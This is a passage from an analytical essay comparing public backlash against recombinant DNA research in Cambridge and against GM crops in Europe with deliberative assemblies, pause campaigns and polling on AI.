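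Vellucci still wanted a ban. He asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council voted down his amendment to prohibit the research and adopted all eight of the board's recommendations. The ordinance passed unanimously, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* noted that even Vellucci voted for it.

The ordinance turned federal guidelines into city law. A 1993 version keeps them in force in Cambridge even if the NIH abolishes them, according to the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022). According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard pressed for federal standards instead of local control, largely because of its friction with the city. Congress passed none of the sixteen bills on the research that its members introduced over the next few years.

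### Why biotechnology companies stayed

In 1981 the council extended the rules to private companies and made them share the cost of enforcement. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that only Vellucci voted against the extension, because he thought DNA work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. Biogen, a Swiss company that Sharp had co-founded, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982. Vellucci came to the ribbon-cutting and said he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

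Several historians think the strict rules helped the industry. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation in Greater Boston made commercial biotechnology possible there. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains that the rules gave companies and their backers more certainty. A laboratory is an expensive building with few other uses, so lenders and property developers wanted some sign that a long-term investment was safe. In a town with no rules, a frightened council could still impose a moratorium after a company had built its laboratory. Cambridge had already debated the issue and passed an ordinance, so a company could look up what it had to do.

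This is plausible, but Cambridge had other attractions. Biogen's founders included professors at MIT and Harvard, who had good reason to want a laboratory near their own. The area around MIT was full of old factories that developers could convert or replace. The developer David Clem built more biotechnology property than anyone else east of the Mississippi by concentrating on land in the city, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023). Biogen also announced that it was coming in the autumn of 1980, before the council had passed its rules for companies, so those rules cannot be what first attracted it, though they may have helped to keep it.

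California is a rough comparison. Genentech, the first large biotechnology company, grew up in South San Francisco, close to two leading universities and plenty of venture capital, without a public settlement like Cambridge's. Universities and money were probably enough to create an industry somewhere near Boston. The ordinance more likely influenced which town got it and how confidently companies could build there. At the least, the country's strictest local biosafety law did not drive the industry away, contrary to what opponents of regulation would have predicted.

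### Questions outside the board's remit

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Many opponents had larger worries. Some thought it wrong to move genes between species, and others saw the experiments as a first step towards engineering human beings. The ordinance Cambridge passed in February 1977 addressed neither concern. The next month, protesters at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences in Washington sang "We shall not be cloned".

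The narrow remit had advantages, however, because eight residents could learn in four months how a containment laboratory works and what might go wrong in one. They could not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in that time, and a city council could not have enforced an answer if they had. But once the city had ruled on safety, there was no forum for the other questions. People raised some of them again, such as who should control modified organisms, when companies planted modified crops.

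### Assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Organisers have consulted the public about AI mainly through deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a representative sample before and after its members read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer participants and lasts longer, and its members write their own proposals.

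The largest recent exercise is a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part online, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical or financial ones, but they became more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls such consultation important but does not commit the company to following the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the partners. The companies asked how agents should behave but did not ask whether to release them.

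A month earlier, the same Stanford lab had run a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that another 340 people formed control groups. Control groups matter because opinion about AI can change in a few weeks for reasons unrelated to deliberation.

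In French-speaking Switzerland, organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted draw produced an assembly of 40. It met over two weekends in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that participants had, on average, a more favourable view of AI by the end.

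That result should be treated with some caution, because the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university that develops AI, organised the assembly and helped to pay for it. An EPFL professor gave the main introduction to the subject, and one of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. Participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, and they may have been right, but Sullivan kept scientists off the Cambridge board to avoid this kind of doubt about neutrality. The assembly also proposed little about the most serious risks. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's preamble calls for limits on autonomous decisions by AI, but none of the 20 proposals sets one.

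Snohomish County, north of Seattle, came closest to the Cambridge model because its elected council supported the process. Organisers sent 15,000 letters and chose 40 residents, 29 of whom took part over three weekends in spring 2026. Each received $500. Proposals needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Participants wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and humans to make all final decisions. They also wanted an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees to classify the county's AI systems by risk. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79% support.

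Some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether and came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, left thinking more about its social effects. Others complained, as critics had in Cambridge, that the remit was too narrow. Jessica Rhodes said facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental harm caused by data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the organisers put in an appendix.

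None of these exercises bound a company or a government. Snohomish councillors said they would consider turning the proposals into law, and HeraldNet expected them to explain which ones they accepted or rejected (*Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*). In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, and its vice-chair was still urging the government to create one in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The problem predates AI, and Leighninger (2026) observes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that excellent processes often produce recommendations that "quietly go nowhere".

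The Cambridge board had no binding power either. In his letter, Sullivan asked it only to advise the city's health commissioner. The board mattered because the council had halted the experiments and had the authority to keep them halted, so Harvard needed the board to reach a conclusion. In Snohomish, members learned on the first weekend that the county already used AI in several departments, including to assist 911 operators, and one member asked why they were there at all.

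*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a far more ambitious body, a global citizens' assembly that would be independent of AI companies and national governments and would help set the speed of frontier development. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would accept a slowdown if they could trust their rivals to slow down too. Outside evaluators could check what each company was doing, but evaluators engaged by the companies will not reassure a rival government. The essay therefore calls for a witness that all sides find credible. An assembly might be such a witness, but it would have no equivalent of the Cambridge moratorium unless governments gave it one.

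### Was the laboratory a real target?

The danger in Cambridge turned out to be much smaller than opponents feared. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of experiment Harvard planned, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. But in 1976 scientists themselves were unsure of the risk, so it was reasonable to ask for precautions. Residents worried about infection were also right to focus on the laboratory, because it would have been the source of any escaped organism, and better containment would have made an escape less likely. A ban in Cambridge would have protected them, but it would have shifted the risk to people living near the next laboratory to take up the work.

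For people who feared the engineering of human beings, one laboratory at Harvard was a symbolic target, because stopping it would not have stopped researchers elsewhere. Vellucci's long quarrel with the university suggests that the laboratory also stood for local resentments that had little to do with DNA.

Backlash delayed the P3 experiments by about seven months and changed how laboratories in the city worked. It later made the research slightly more expensive for companies, which had to help pay for enforcement. It did not stop the work or push it out of Cambridge.

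## Genetically modified crops in Europe

The Cambridge board left open who should control modified organisms and whether anyone wanted them. Both questions arose again in the 1990s, when companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose genes scientists have altered directly instead of through breeding. American farmers adopted GM soya, maize and cotton within a few years. The European Union approved some of the same crops, then stopped approving more. By 2018, GM crops covered more than 70 million hectares in the United States and about 100,000 in Europe.

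European opposition to GM crops arose without any accident involving one. The evidence since then has mostly supported the companies on safety, but most of Europe still does not grow the crops. Surveys from the time suggest one reason is that many people rejected GM food because they saw no point in it, so reassurance about risk did not answer their objection.

### How opinion turned, 1996–1999

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Governments that had vouched for beef were now vouching for GM food, though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Unlabelled American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans reached Europe the same year. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed in February 1997. *Agricultural Biotechnology and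 Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) recalls that within three days press coverage had moved from cloning animals for medicine to eugenics and designer babies.

In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats in his laboratory had stunted growth and weakened immunity after eating GM potatoes. His employer, the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, suspended him within days. No company sold the potatoes, and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. But to people who already distrusted official reassurance, the suspension looked like an attempt to silence him.

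Supermarkets responded to this unease by dropping GM ingredients. Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, did so in 1998, and the large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Gaskell thought they were protecting their competitive position more than their customers' health. Shoppers in his focus groups concluded that the ingredients were unsafe: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

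Few people took part in the campaign against GM crops in Europe. In *Go Mobilize*, a study of what the GM protests imply for campaigns to pause AI, Charlie Harrison (2023) found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups blocked ships, tore up field trials and occupied Monsanto's headquarters. They had allies in office, including the German Greens, who entered government in 1998. Joschka Fischer, the Green foreign minister, said of GM food and the European public, "It does not matter what research shows; they just do not want it," according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*.

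GM crops had few defenders in Europe. European biotechnology companies employed 39,000 people in 1996–97, compared with 153,000 in the United States, according to estimates cited in a paper by Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel that Just Food summarised. The leading crop companies were American and Swiss.

Shoppers had little reason to object when supermarkets withdrew GM products, because the crops mainly benefited farmers. Nearly all were engineered to survive a weedkiller, poison insects, or both. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops have raised farm incomes by $384.9 billion. The figure comes from a consultancy, but it is consistent with how quickly farmers adopted the crops. European shoppers received almost none of that money. One exception was a tomato purée that two British supermarkets sold from 1996, which was cheaper than the ordinary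 kind. It was labelled as genetically modified and sold well until the wider controversy over GM food hurt its sales.

### Usefulness, morality and risk

Companies and regulators mostly assumed that the public had overestimated the danger. The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues tested this assumption with the 1999 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Its 16,082 respondents judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it.

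*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) uses a regression to estimate how well people's answers on usefulness, moral acceptability and risk each predict their support when the other two stay constant. On a standardised scale, usefulness and moral acceptability had weights of 0.5 to 0.7, while risk typically had a weight between 0.2 and 0.35. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, risk did not appear to influence support at all in the 1996 survey.

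Respondents fell into four groups based on their answers to two more concrete questions: whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it endangered future generations. The figures cover the 4,524 people who took a side on both.

| | Saw a risk | Saw no risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw benefits** | 18% of respondents, of whom 52% supported GM food | 14%, of whom 81% supported it |
| **Saw no benefits** | 62%, of whom 17% supported it | 6%, of whom 27% supported it |

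Among people who saw no benefit in GM food, support was only ten percentage points higher for those who saw no risk than for those who saw one. Among people who saw a risk, support was 35 points higher for those who also saw a benefit. The largest group saw a risk and no benefit, so a campaign that convinced them only that GM food was safe would have won over few of them. Gaskell and colleagues compare GM food with mobile phones, which spread quickly despite well-publicised fears about brain damage because people found them useful. They also note that 69% of Americans called GM food useful, against 46% of Europeans.

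GM food lacked both pragmatic and moral legitimacy, as defined earlier, but the survey can't show which judgement came first. Someone who dislikes the idea of GM food may call it useless, immoral and dangerous for that reason alone, a possibility that Gaskell and colleagues discuss. Moral acceptability is also very close to support, so it is unsurprising that it predicts support.

In the same surveys, consistent opponents of GM food rose only from 20% of all respondents in 1996 to 24% in 1999, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. The often-cited rise in opposition from 39% to 53% leaves out everyone who skipped a question or gave an unusual combination of answers. Countries also differed widely. In 1999, opponents made up 81% of the decided public in Greece and 25% in the Netherlands.

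### From moratorium to gene editing

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU needed the agreement of enough national governments, so a minority of them could block it. Approvals had in practice stopped in 1998, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules. No law imposed this moratorium, which *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes as a political decision. Approvals resumed in 2004.

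The new system required a label on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9% GM, even a refined oil in which no modified DNA remained. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label. Food companies mostly left out GM ingredients to avoid the label, so GM food stayed off the shelves after it became legal again. Farmers kept importing GM soya for their animals.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In September 2006 its panel found that a general moratorium had operated between June 1999 and August 2003 (WTO, 2006). It found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that the EU had broken trade rules in handling 24 of the 27 products at issue. The panel rejected several of the other claims, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Its interim report had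 found that bans by six individual countries lacked a scientific basis, according to Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006). The ruling had little practical effect because the moratorium was already over and retailers still did not want the products.

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree on GM crops and adopted a directive that let governments ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries and regions of two others used it. Farmers in Spain and Portugal still grow an insect-resistant maize, the only GM crop grown commercially in the EU.

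Gene editing reopened the debate over Europe's GM rules because it can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding DNA from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules covered such plants. After five years of argument, the European Commission proposed an exemption, which Parliament and the member states adopted on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the new regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover these plants until then.

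The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from most of the GM rules. Seed bags must carry a label so that farmers can choose, but food made from the plants need not. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still require a risk assessment and a food label, and national governments can still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

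A plant that tolerates a herbicide or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Those are the two traits Europe refused in the 1990s. Lawmakers have in effect eased the rules for a different generation of products, such as low-gluten wheat, whose benefits shoppers might notice. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Companies can patent the new plants, and the main safeguard for breeders is a voluntary code on fair licensing.

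### The safety evidence and the critics' remaining case

The most thorough review of the first generation of GM crops is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a committee examined almost 900 publications. The committee found no substantiated evidence that eating GM crops is riskier than eating conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems. It acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. Insect-resistant crops may have improved health, because farm workers suffered fewer insecticide poisonings.

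The benefits to farmers are also well supported. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, increased farmers' profits by 68% and cut pesticide use by 37%. Industry funding made no significant difference to the results.

Those averages combine two traits with very different results. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by 25% and cut pesticide quantities by 42%, while herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by 9% and did not reduce pesticide quantities. So the critics had a point about herbicides. In many places weeds have evolved resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that most GM crops tolerate, and the National Academies found that early falls in herbicide use generally did not last. The committee added that the weight of herbicide used is a poor measure of harm,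 since some herbicides are far more toxic than others.

The committee also found no sign that GM crops had changed how fast American yields were growing. This can be consistent with the 22% gain, because Klümper and Qaim attribute that gain to less pest damage rather than higher potential yields, and American farmers already controlled pests fairly well. Gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, so Europe gave up less by refusing the crops than a poorer region would have.

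Another objection to GM crops is that a few companies should not own the seed supply. Safety studies do not address this objection, so someone can accept every finding of the National Academies and still hold it. Around 2000, Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis held roughly half of the GM seed market. Patents let them forbid farmers to replant harvested seed, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld Monsanto's claim against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had done so.

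### Research abroad and the dispute over Golden Rice

European field trials of GM crops fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison attributes part of the decline to activists who destroyed trials, often in secret, to make research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology.

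Strict approval rules also favoured the companies that campaigners most disliked, such as Monsanto, because they could afford to comply. According to a 2011 industry survey, bringing a new GM trait to market cost $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. The industry had a motive to make regulation look expensive, but even a fraction of that sum would deter a university or a small seed company.

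The most serious accusation against the campaigners is that they helped delay Golden Rice, which two European scientists, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, presented in 2000. The rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay.

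That estimate assumes the rice was ready for farmers long before it was. The original version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was agronomic, because breeders had struggled to add the trait to local varieties without losing yield. Their account explains much of the delay in the first decade better than activism does.

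It explains less of what came later. Protesters in the Philippines wrecked a field trial in 2013. The government approved cultivation in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 after a case brought by Greenpeace and local farmers' groups. Some children have therefore probably gone blind or died because of the opposition, though far fewer than the estimate for India would suggest. It is harder to say how much of this to blame on Europe, since the decisions were made in Asia, even if European campaigners and rules influenced them.

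### What Harrison concluded about pausing AI

Harrison chose GM crops as a model for AI because both were new, profitable technologies with powerful backers and neither had led to a disaster on the scale of Fukushima. The historical half of the study is stronger because it rests on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, compared with about ten hours of work on social movements and AI. Harrison also discloses having taken part in AI protests.

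According to the study, the events that turned Europeans against GM food had no logical connection with it. Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep made people more suspicious, and campaigners were already organised by then. Harrison infers that mass redundancies or a strike by safety researchers could set off a movement to pause AI, even without an AI disaster. If so, the timing and subject of a backlash could have little to do with the danger that experts worry about most.

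Harrison nevertheless expected a pause to be hard to win. European campaigners against GM crops had the support of governing parties, but in 2023 Harrison could identify no governing party that wanted to pause AI. In Europe, any stubborn country could also hold up the rest. American states could not do the same, since a developer facing strict rules in California could move to Texas. Boycotts also looked weak, because AI companies were not building their models for short-term profit and gave many of them away. Harrison recommended that protesters talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, look for allies among artists, and leave chip factories alone.

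Harrison was optimistic partly because the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s probably outspent the AI lobby of 2023. That reason is weaker now because AI companies have grown enormously since then, as Harrison warned they might.

The larger difficulty is that people use AI every day, whereas European shoppers gave up nothing they valued when supermarkets removed GM soya. Harrison replies that a pause would apply to future models and leave people with the ones they have. That is a fair answer for a short pause, but it gets weaker the longer the pause lasts, as people begin to want the medical or scientific advances that a better model might have brought.

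### Which complaints had a real target

Any harm to human health from genetically modified food was much smaller than campaigners claimed, so removing it from shops did little or nothing to protect people. Asking for more tests in 1998 was still reasonable, because the evidence was thin and officials had just been wrong about the safety of beef.

Critics were right that herbicide-tolerant crops encouraged reliance on a single weedkiller, but European opposition made little distinction between these and insect-resistant crops, which reduced spraying. Patented seeds did add to the power of a few companies, but expensive approvals kept out their smaller competitors. Limits on patents or mergers would have been a better way to address corporate control.

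People who wanted to know what they were eating had good reason to object to unlabelled soya, and the labelling law met their demand. The three questions are less useful for people who thought GM food unnatural, because those people were not predicting a harm. Half of the supporters in the 1999 survey also agreed that GM food threatened the natural order. The National Academies' committee saw no health reason to require labels, but treated the decision as one about values that science alone could not settle.

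Backlash stopped the cultivation of GM crops in most of Europe, delayed approvals by about five years and made research more expensive. It also changed which products European law favours. Much of the research and cultivation moved abroad. Companies took their laboratories to the United States, and European pigs and chickens eat GM soya from Brazil and Argentina, where local people live with any effects of the spraying.

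## What people object to in AI

Unlike GM food in Europe, AI is useful to many of the people who worry about it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, but only about one in ten feels more excited than concerned about AI.

Surveys show widespread unease about AI in the United States and much less in parts of Asia. Americans object most to false information, lost jobs and the decline of human abilities. Large majorities also support regulation, though how large depends heavily on the question. But most voters care more about the cost of living than about AI.

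### Concern, trust and the young

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In 2021, the figures were 37% and 18%.

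Almost all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern reached 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level.

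In 2021, young adults were the least worried age group in Pew's survey, with 31% of those under 30 more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026, 55% were. Gallup found that 47% of young adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Worry about jobs seems to be a large part of the reason. In two years, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades rose from 61% to 73%, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults.

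Distrust of AI companies is older and steadier. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but its question covers every business that uses the technology, so the result is weaker evidence about developers. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, which casts doubt on the hope that regulation will restore trust in the industry.

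### Party and country

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the gap had closed. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The parties have since diverged on trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in AI companies, whereas in 2024 the two were level. Over the same period, the share lacking confidence in the government as a regulator rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, so much of that shift probably reflects who is in office. In July 2026, 51% of Americans agreed with neither party's approach to AI, according to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms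 Has Landed*.

American opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. It found that 59% thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous, so at least a tenth must hold both views. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. Two-thirds of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while more than 60% of people in India, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria expected the opposite. Online panels in poorer countries overrepresent urban and educated people, which probably makes those countries look keener on AI than they are. But Japan and Singapore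 are rich, so sampling doesn't explain all of the difference.

### Ranking the objections

No large survey has compared all the common objections side by side, and their ranking changes with the method. In 2024, Pew asked Americans how concerned they were about each of several possible harms. Inaccurate information caused more concern than job losses or the loss of human connection, which were almost tied.

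A year later, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and asked those who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) presents the survey, and the figures here come from New Space Economy. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, including the fear that people will become lazy and stop thinking for themselves. Another 18% cited misinformation, 17% loss of human control over AI, and 11% malicious uses such as scams, while only 9% mentioned jobs.

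Misinformation and the loss of human abilities or relationships therefore rank high by either method. Jobs rank high when a pollster mentions them but low in answers to the open question. That question was asked in June 2025, though, and anxiety about work has grown since then, so jobs would probably rank higher now.

Nearly twice as many people raised loss of control unprompted as raised jobs, although many commentators assume that ordinary people never think about it. When pollsters do mention it, eight in ten Americans say they want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, the same proportion as want it to prioritise protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But respondents may take "human control" to mean either having a person check a loan decision or preventing a catastrophe.

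Energy has become a more prominent objection to AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans grew more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the year to September 2026. That month, a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, considerably more than the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in general. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) quotes Quinnipiac professor Tamilla Triantoro, who thinks AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

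Harm to children and the concentration of power are the hardest objections to rank, because pollsters seldom list them with the other worries. Economic fairness was central to the pessimism in an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Concern about fairness is close to a complaint about power, but someone could worry about who gets the money without objecting to how much a few companies control.

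### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Some researchers and campaigners argue that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this case. If the argument is right, warnings about extinction could weaken support for rules on discrimination or fraud.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the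 greater concern throughout.

These experiments are good evidence that one worry doesn't crowd out another in individual readers' minds. They are weaker evidence about politics, because legislatures have a fixed number of days and newspapers a fixed number of reporters to divide among issues. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

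### Where the public and experts disagree

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences. The first three rows below come from Pew and the rest from Stanford HAI.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly concerned about inaccurate information** | 66% | 70% |
| **Highly concerned about less human connection** | 57% | 37% |
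| **Highly concerned about job losses** | 56% | 25% |
| **Expect a good effect on how people do their jobs** | 23% | 73% |
| **Expect a good effect on the economy** | 21% | 69% |
| **Expect a good effect on medical care** | 44% | 84% |
| **Expect a good effect on elections** | 9% | 11% |

AI experts and the public agree about information and elections but differ greatly about work. Forecasts suggest that the public underestimates what AI can do rather than overestimating it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked both groups how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert expected 18% and the median member of the public 10%. Where the groups disagreed about capabilities, the public usually expected slower progress.

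The experts expected AI to advance faster but worried less about jobs. They may understand better how new tools create work, though they also earn their living from AI, and few were in much danger of losing their own jobs to it in 2024. Even so, 39% of them expected fewer jobs over twenty years and only 19% expected more, so their optimism about work seems to rest more on what AI will do for people who keep their jobs. These answers are two years old, and experts might answer differently now that AI systems can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

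### How wording changes support for regulation

In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76% prioritised safety in AI and 12% prioritised innovation. Ipsos and Google had earlier asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. In the United States, 53% chose innovation.

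The polls' different samples and dates can hardly account for a 41-point gap, but their wording can. "Safety" sounds good to almost everyone, while "innovation" on its own is abstract and people associate it with companies. The Ipsos and Google question pairs innovation with medical advances and describes regulation as protecting industries instead of people. Google, which sells AI, paid for that poll, and advocates of regulation can quote the other one.

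Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". The Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey covering all 50 states, offered that option in 2025 when it asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were unsure. By contrast, Quinnipiac found that 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development. Both results may be accurate, because many people like the idea of a safety standard but have no opinion about federal policy.

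Polls that ask whether people agree with a proposal also suffer from acquiescence, or agreement bias. Some respondents tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, especially on subjects they have not thought about. This inflates support for bans, because the ban is usually the proposal they are asked to agree with. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 47% of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although nearly all Americans eat meat. When another group, Rethink Priorities, later reworded the question, fewer than one in five supported a ban. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 63% of Americans favoured banning AI smarter than humans. That figure is suspect for the same reason, though nobody knows how far it would fall if the question were reworded.

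Two polls suggest that question wording has a smaller effect on support for pausing AI. In spring 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. YouGov described the letter to Americans and found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support was 7 to 10 points lower with the neutral wording, but still about twice the opposition.

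Public opinion leans the same way however the question is worded, except in the Ipsos and Google question, which raised the prospect of cures. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said it was advancing too quickly. A politician could safely conclude that voters would tolerate slower development, but not that most of them want a ban.

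### How much voters care

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and politicians often ignore opinions that do not affect votes. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That question covered AI alone, and AI ranks lower when people consider it alongside other issues. When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 1,119 adults in October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote in the midterm elections, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes.

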